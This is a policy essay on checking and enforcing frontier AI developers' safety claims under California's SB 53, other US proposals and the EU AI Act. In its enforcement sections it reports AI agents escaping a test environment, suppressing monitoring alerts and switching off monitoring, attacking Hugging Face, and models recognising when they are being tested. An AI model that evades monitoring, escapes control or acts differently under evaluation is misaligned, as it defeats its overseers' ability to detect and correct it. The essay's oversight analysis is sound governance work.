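The trials also have to resemble real use. Customers and criminals will try things that no tester thought of, and the failure rate on those could be much higher. Running more trials of the same kind wouldn't show this.

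Developers can also report only the failures they notice. Anthropic's first scan used AI agents to search the transcripts and missed a set in which the models also had internet access. The company discovered that set in August while preparing data for the outside reviewer METR, and found a fourth incident in it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others of similar severity. The second search is far more reassuring than the first, though Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models and may share some of their blind spots.

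### The tested model and the model in use

Developers keep training a model until shortly before its release, so they run many tests on an earlier version. In its model card for Grok 4 Fast, xAI (2025) stated that it had run every evaluation on a "near-final release checkpoint", meaning a saved copy from near the end of training. The remaining training may change very little, but a developer can also use it to adjust how readily the model refuses requests, which would considerably alter the results of some safety tests.

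The model is also only part of what customers use. xAI, for example, adds instructions about its safety policy to each conversation in the version it sells to other businesses, and it filters what users type. A developer can test the model alone to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, or test the whole product to learn what a customer could do. Readers need to know which was tested, and a developer may have good reason to report both.

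Some of the most capable models never reach customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, a month before publication. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks that is now quite a long delay. A report can be accurate as of its coverage date and still omit a newer model that the company's researchers are using by the time anyone reads it.

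### METR's questions about Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports contain much more than a one-sentence statement that a model lacks a capability. METR has reviewed several of them and mostly agreed that the risk was low, but it has often questioned the reasoning.

For METR's review of the February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement was over Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether a model has harmful tendencies. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened those results (METR, 2026).

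Anthropic responded by revising its document. METR received the new version on 3 March, reviewed it too, and published both reviews with a list of the differences between them. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* listed as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

METR was more critical of the treatment of the risk of AI automating research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The criticism again led to changes, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version along the lines of the changes it had already seen.

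METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) cover the part on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the outcome in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

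In the report, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the method used to reach the stronger conclusion is hard to judge from outside.

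Four moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each would miss a hidden problem one time in five and their errors are unrelated, all four would miss it only one time in 625. But if a model that recognises tests could mislead all four together in 10 percent of cases, the chance of missing the problem is at least 10 percent, however many similar pieces of evidence the developer adds. The alignment assessment clearly depends on tests, and the experience with earlier models probably does in part. An outsider would need to know how much the four pieces of evidence share the same weaknesses before accepting "very unlikely".

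METR had much more non-public data for the part on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This disagreement matters for compliance because whether a developer has kept its own rules can depend on which side of a threshold a model falls. METR and Anthropic agreed about the level of danger and had access to much of the same evidence, yet they could still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report, so a reader can't simply compare the two reports to see how close its models were getting to the threshold. A state official with only a short public summary would have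 little chance of determining whether a model had crossed it.

### What would make a result easier to check

Under preregistration, a developer writes down its tests, the number of attempts and the passing score before it sees any results, and files them with a regulator. This stops it from choosing the most flattering version afterwards. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one version of a test by luck, and the results are independent, a company that tries ten versions has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one pass to report. Preregistration would also have prevented Google from choosing a different older model for each comparison. It doesn't improve a weak test, and can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

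A private test set keeps the questions from the developer, so they can't enter the model's training data, either deliberately or through automated data collection. A government body or an independent group could hold the questions. But outsiders can't judge questions they haven't seen, so they have to trust whoever wrote them. The questions also become less private each time someone runs them on a developer's own computers, and a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions.

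Replication, in which a second team repeats the test, can catch software errors, careless grading and results that depend on a particular wording. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty and document their test settings so that others can replicate their tests. But two teams that run the same flawed test will get the same wrong answer, so the second team should also measure the same capability with a different method.

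To replicate a result, an evaluator needs the version of the model that the developer tested, and often needs to run it without safeguards, on terms that both parties have agreed. The developer could show that the tested and released versions match by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights at testing and again at release. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, but the fingerprint would not show whether the change mattered. Even with the right model, an evaluator with two weeks can run only a limited number of trials, so the statistical problem remains.

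A developer could make its results much easier to judge at little cost by reporting them in more detail. Instead of stating that the model did not show the capability, it might write:

> We tested the released version of the model, with its safeguards switched off, on 50 tasks that we had registered with the regulator on 2 March. It made 20 attempts at each. Biologists graded the answers and found no successes. In 140 of the 1,000 attempts, the model wrote that it might be in a test. We did not train it on these tasks or use the results to choose between versions.

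This paragraph shows that the true success rate could be as high as 0.3 percent if the 1,000 attempts were independent, and as high as 5.8 percent if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. It also shows that 14 percent of the time, the model wrote that it suspected a test, and an evaluator with access to the model could repeat the work. The paragraph doesn't show how often the model suspected a test without writing it down, and at present neither the developer nor an outside evaluator could reliably find out.

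## Judging compliance and setting penalties

Enforcers have to decide whether a developer kept its commitments, whether a failure was serious enough to punish, and how large the penalty should be, all before every test result is certain. In California, the Attorney General decides whether to sue, and a court decides whether the developer broke the law. Both have to work from the developer's own safety framework, because SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

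In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Turning promises into checkable statements

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its safety framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI divides loss-of-control risk into three tiers. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection. At Tier 3, monitoring can't rule out that the model is escaping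 human control.

The Midas Project complains that OpenAI assigned no tiers to its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models don't mention the tiers.

Whether this breaks the law depends on exactly what OpenAI promised. The table turns the relevant passages into questions that evidence could answer.

| What OpenAI wrote | What an enforcer could check | Where the evidence is |
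|---|---|---|
| "Currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm" from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Is there an estimate for each model, dated before its release? | Inside OpenAI |
| It uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | If it used none, who decided that, and why? | Inside OpenAI |
| It reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk | Did the people who approved the release see a tier? | Inside OpenAI |
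| It documents why the risks are acceptable | Does the document exist? | Inside OpenAI |
| It publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting" at launch | What was public on launch day? | In public |

An outside group can check only the last row. To check the other rows, an enforcer needs dated internal documents, interviews with the people who approved the release, or an auditor who has reviewed both.

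The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" weakens the allegation about missing tiers, because OpenAI can argue that tiers did not suit a particular model. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and it never defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, so it can hardly have broken a promise to assign one there. At most nine tiers are missing, one for each of three categories across three models.

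The first row is harder to explain away because OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the risk of losing control. If it made such an estimate for Astra, its own promise required it to publish details, and SB 53 required at least a summary. If it made no estimate, it did not do what it had told the public it does.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older set of internal rules that it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how those practices fit specific legal requirements. Under the older rules, OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks, "critical". An enforcer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had assessed this risk properly and only used the wrong label.

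This defence is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* does report that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls. But a model that behaves better than its predecessor may still be able to evade monitoring, and that ability is what separates Tier 2 from Tier 1.

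The allegation about loss of control looks fairly strong on the public evidence, though OpenAI's internal records could still disprove it. California is not known to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December. When the Midas Project made an earlier accusation in February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Deciding what is material

California's penalty clause has no exception for trivial breaches. The severity of a breach affects only the size of the fine, although the Attorney General can choose not to sue. The Illinois auditors will have to decide for themselves which departures from a framework are material.

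One reasonable test is whether the missing information could have changed a decision by the company, a regulator or the public. A missing loss-of-control tier passes this test, unlike a late list of supported languages, because OpenAI would have had to state whether Astra could reliably evade monitoring. Less than two months earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). One of OpenAI's examples of Tier 2 is a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring systems.

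### Compliance without adequacy

OpenAI could repair much of the alleged breach by publishing a few lines, such as "Loss of control: Tier 2". This would inform the public without making the model safer. A higher tier wouldn't trigger any particular safeguard. Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI committed itself to different measures for each tier, but in the framework it promises only "appropriate" ones.

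A company can also test a model carefully and add strong safeguards, but fail to comply because it forgets to publish the results. An enforcer therefore needs to judge compliance and adequacy separately. SB 53 penalizes only noncompliance.

California has turned to older laws to challenge the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. On adequacy, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that it misled the public and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified,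 and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The older laws also let private groups sue. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, but four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have filed their own unfair competition suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not fines. By early December, neither suit had produced a ruling on whether a developer broke the law.

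### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Suppose one developer promises to publish a risk tier for every model on launch day, and another promises to "assess risks as appropriate". If neither publishes anything, only the first has clearly broken its promise. This gives companies a reason to make their promises vaguer in the next version.

The Midas Project's February accusation against OpenAI shows how ambiguous wording can leave compliance open to dispute. OpenAI had rated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework then required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not applied them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently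 for long periods. OpenAI admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this independence, so it relied on indirect tests.

OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it at the time of release and judged whether the model met the condition. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could adopt the same approach for safety frameworks. This would discourage ambiguity but do little about a promise like "we take appropriate measures", which is clear but commits the company to almost nothing.

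The main argument for enforcing self-written promises is that outsiders can compare them once they are public. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Journalists, customers and legislators can use scores like these to ask why one company promises less than another.

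The scores also show that comparison had not led companies to make detailed promises by the end of 2025. They date from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show how legal enforcement affects the wording. Repeating the exercise every year would be an inexpensive way to find out. If scores fell after the first fine, that would probably mean companies were promising less to protect themselves.

SB 53 limits vagueness somewhat by requiring a developer to describe how it handles each subject the law lists. The Attorney General could argue that an empty description is not a "compliant document", but nobody knows yet how little detail a court would accept.

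### Carnegie's case for trust and verification

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but that harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. In their view, the law mainly serves to produce evidence for better laws later.

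Singer and colleagues think California's early choices about how to implement SB 53 will matter for years. The state must decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports so that the serious ones get attention first. They call the law a critical first step and want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

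Critics say that California's SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law makes companies disclose what they intend to do without verifying that they do it.

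The OpenAI case supports the critics on this point. A non-profit noticed the missing tiers by reading public documents, and a magazine reported them. The Attorney General says that when he subpoenaed OpenAI about its security incidents, the company sent back a "smattering" of public information, its own blog posts and some redacted messages. If the state had inspected the company regularly, it would have depended less on that reply.

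### A federal minimum standard

In its federal blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes changing both what companies must promise and who checks those promises. The rules would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks in five areas: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and autonomy. It would update the standards on a fixed cycle but could never reduce the level of safety they provide.

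Under this plan, a company could gain little by writing a vague framework. It would have to explain how it evaluates each risk and why its methods are sufficient. It would also have to set thresholds, based on a model's behaviour or test results, at which it must act. OpenAI's phrase "where appropriate and practicable" would probably not meet that requirement.

Under the blueprint, private verifiers could eventually help judge compliance, because this means comparing a company's conduct with a published text. Judging adequacy would be left to the government alone, since it amounts to deciding how much risk the public should bear. This division seems sensible, but the two questions will often overlap. If a company promises "sufficient" testing in its framework, a verifier can't judge compliance without deciding how much testing is enough.

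At first, government examiners would do all the checking. In the second phase, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each area of risk. In the last phase, private verifiers would do most of the checking, with one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Officials would still do some examinations to keep their skills. Checking would move to private verifiers only in areas where an official had certified that enough competent ones existed. Without that certification, the government would continue to do all the checking.

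A regulator can catch a lenient verifier by comparing its report with a second verifier's. Suppose the verifier chosen by the developer misses half of all serious breaches and the one chosen by the government misses a fifth. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only a tenth of the breaches, and a large difference between their reports would prompt an investigation. The benefit of using two verifiers shrinks if both rely on the same tests or the same company documents.

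The plan would also give senior officials an emergency power to halt a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The plan doesn't propose a maximum fine, so it is unclear how much a company would lose by ignoring an ordinary order to improve its framework.

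### Who can check

| Checker | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Can compel answers and start a case | Few specialists, and no routine view inside the company |
| Auditor the company pays | Sees internal documents every year | Wants the company to hire it again |
| Evaluator placed inside the company | Can see problems as they happen | May depend on the company's goodwill or come to share its outlook |
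| Whistleblower | Knows what the company left out of its records | Risks a career, and may see only part of the story |

State agencies compete with the companies they supervise for the same few experts. By the time Carnegie published its report, one of the report's 13 writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another had moved to Anthropic. A member of the report's advisory group had gone to OpenAI.

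A regulator could do this work with a fairly small staff. If it examined five developers in five areas of risk every three months, it would carry out 100 examinations a year. If each examination took four specialists three weeks, the work would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time staff. Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost far less than a single developer spends on compute in a week. Finding 26 qualified people without close ties to the industry would probably be harder than paying them.

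Paid auditors depend on the companies they judge. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). In November, experts advising California's governor recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. They also recommended that the state itself consider assigning audits.

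California's governor signed two laws in September that partly prepare for independent testing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts' proposals would go further and make independent testing compulsory. Khan warns that the methods and certified assessors needed for such audits don't exist yet, so a licence might at first be evidence of little more than a developer's good intentions.

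Americans for Responsible Innovation would also send all fees through a fund that the regulator runs, rotate the examiners, and limit how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one developer. The revenue limit is hard to meet with so few customers. If a verifier works only for five developers that pay equal fees, each supplies 20 percent of its revenue, so a limit below 20 percent would force it to find other work.

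**Evaluators placed inside companies** could catch problems that an annual audit would miss. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks the company had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. An evaluator with live access to the monitoring records and no stake in a product launch might have raised the alarm sooner, but only if they were looking at the right records.

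Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators check its published figures, and METR's reviews of its risk reports, are steps in this direction. But both arrangements are voluntary, and Anthropic could have blocked METR's August review. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a standing government team instead, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest US banks. The team would not need the company's permission to stay, and rotating its members would make them less likely to adopt the company's point of view.

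Whistleblowers can show an investigator which document matters. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the act would not protect an engineer on another team who saw falsified records. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protected group and removed contractors from it. The governor's experts now want the state to cover contractors and former employees.

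Under the act, a protected employee who suffers retaliation can obtain only court orders and lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). An employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares might therefore well stay silent. A law could offer informants a share of the fine, but a tenth of a $1 million fine would be little compensation for ending a career in AI.

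### Enforcement in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the European Commission can judge whether a company's assessment was good enough, as well as whether the company kept its own promises.

Its first major test concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic hacks. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests for information in the autumn and received their replies on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the replies. It had not yet announced the formal investigations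 that Bloomberg expects.

A formal investigation would only open a case, and the companies could still dispute whether the Act covers models in testing. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face took place in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August, although the underlying duties were already in force. The Commission would also be acting under political pressure, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

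Giving incomplete or misleading information to the Commission is much riskier for a company than giving it to California's Attorney General, because under Article 101 of the Act it can carry the same maximum fine as breaking the safety rules.

### Fines that cost less than compliance

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the company saves through the breach. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion could save $400 million by skipping required safety work. The table shows the largest fine it would face for one breach.

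| Law | Maximum fine | Largest fine for this developer | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | More than one in three |

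The developer would come out $399 million ahead even if California caught it every time. An earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but that would have made little difference.

The EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion deters a developer from skipping $400 million of safety work if the developer expects a greater than one-in-three chance of being caught. At a one-in-four chance, the expected fine is $300 million, so the developer still saves money by skipping the work. If better protection for whistleblowers raised the chance to 40 percent, the expected fine would be $480 million and the developer would do the work. The Commission may also impose less than the maximum. A fine of $600 million would deter the developer only if the chance of being caught were above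 two in three.

California's penalty clause doesn't specify how to count violations, so fines could add up if one failure counted as many. OpenAI's nine missing tiers might count as one violation, three (one for each model) or nine, and the most it could owe for them would be $1 million, $3 million or $9 million. To reach $400 million, the state would have to prove 400 violations.

An enforcer can make the same fine deter more by also ordering the developer to do the work it skipped. If caught, the developer then loses both the fine and the $400 million it saved. In the EU example, the detection rate needed falls from one in three to one in four, because $400 million is a quarter of the combined $1,600 million loss. In California, it falls only to 99.75 percent.

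The unfair competition suit against OpenAI relies on other remedies for much the same reason. Its fines are even smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though it might count differently. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. Taking away profits alone doesn't deter a company that expects to escape detection some of the time, since it would keep the profits in those cases. A court order can be more costly. A company with $40 billion of annual revenue would lose about $1.5 billion of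 sales if it had to stop selling its models for two weeks.

Raising California's maximum fine to EU levels without changing anything else could backfire. A developer that faced a $1.2 billion fine for breaking its own framework would have a much stronger reason to promise as little as possible. The largest fines should therefore be for violating minimum standards written by the government, and for lying or concealment. Honest failures to keep voluntary promises that go beyond those standards should carry smaller fines.

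Penalties also have to leave companies better off reporting bad news than hiding it. Suppose reporting a serious incident costs a developer $30 million in delays and lost customers, and the state discovers one hidden incident in ten. The penalty for hiding an incident would have to exceed $300 million to make reporting cheaper. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes never penalising a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, which would help by lowering the cost of reporting.
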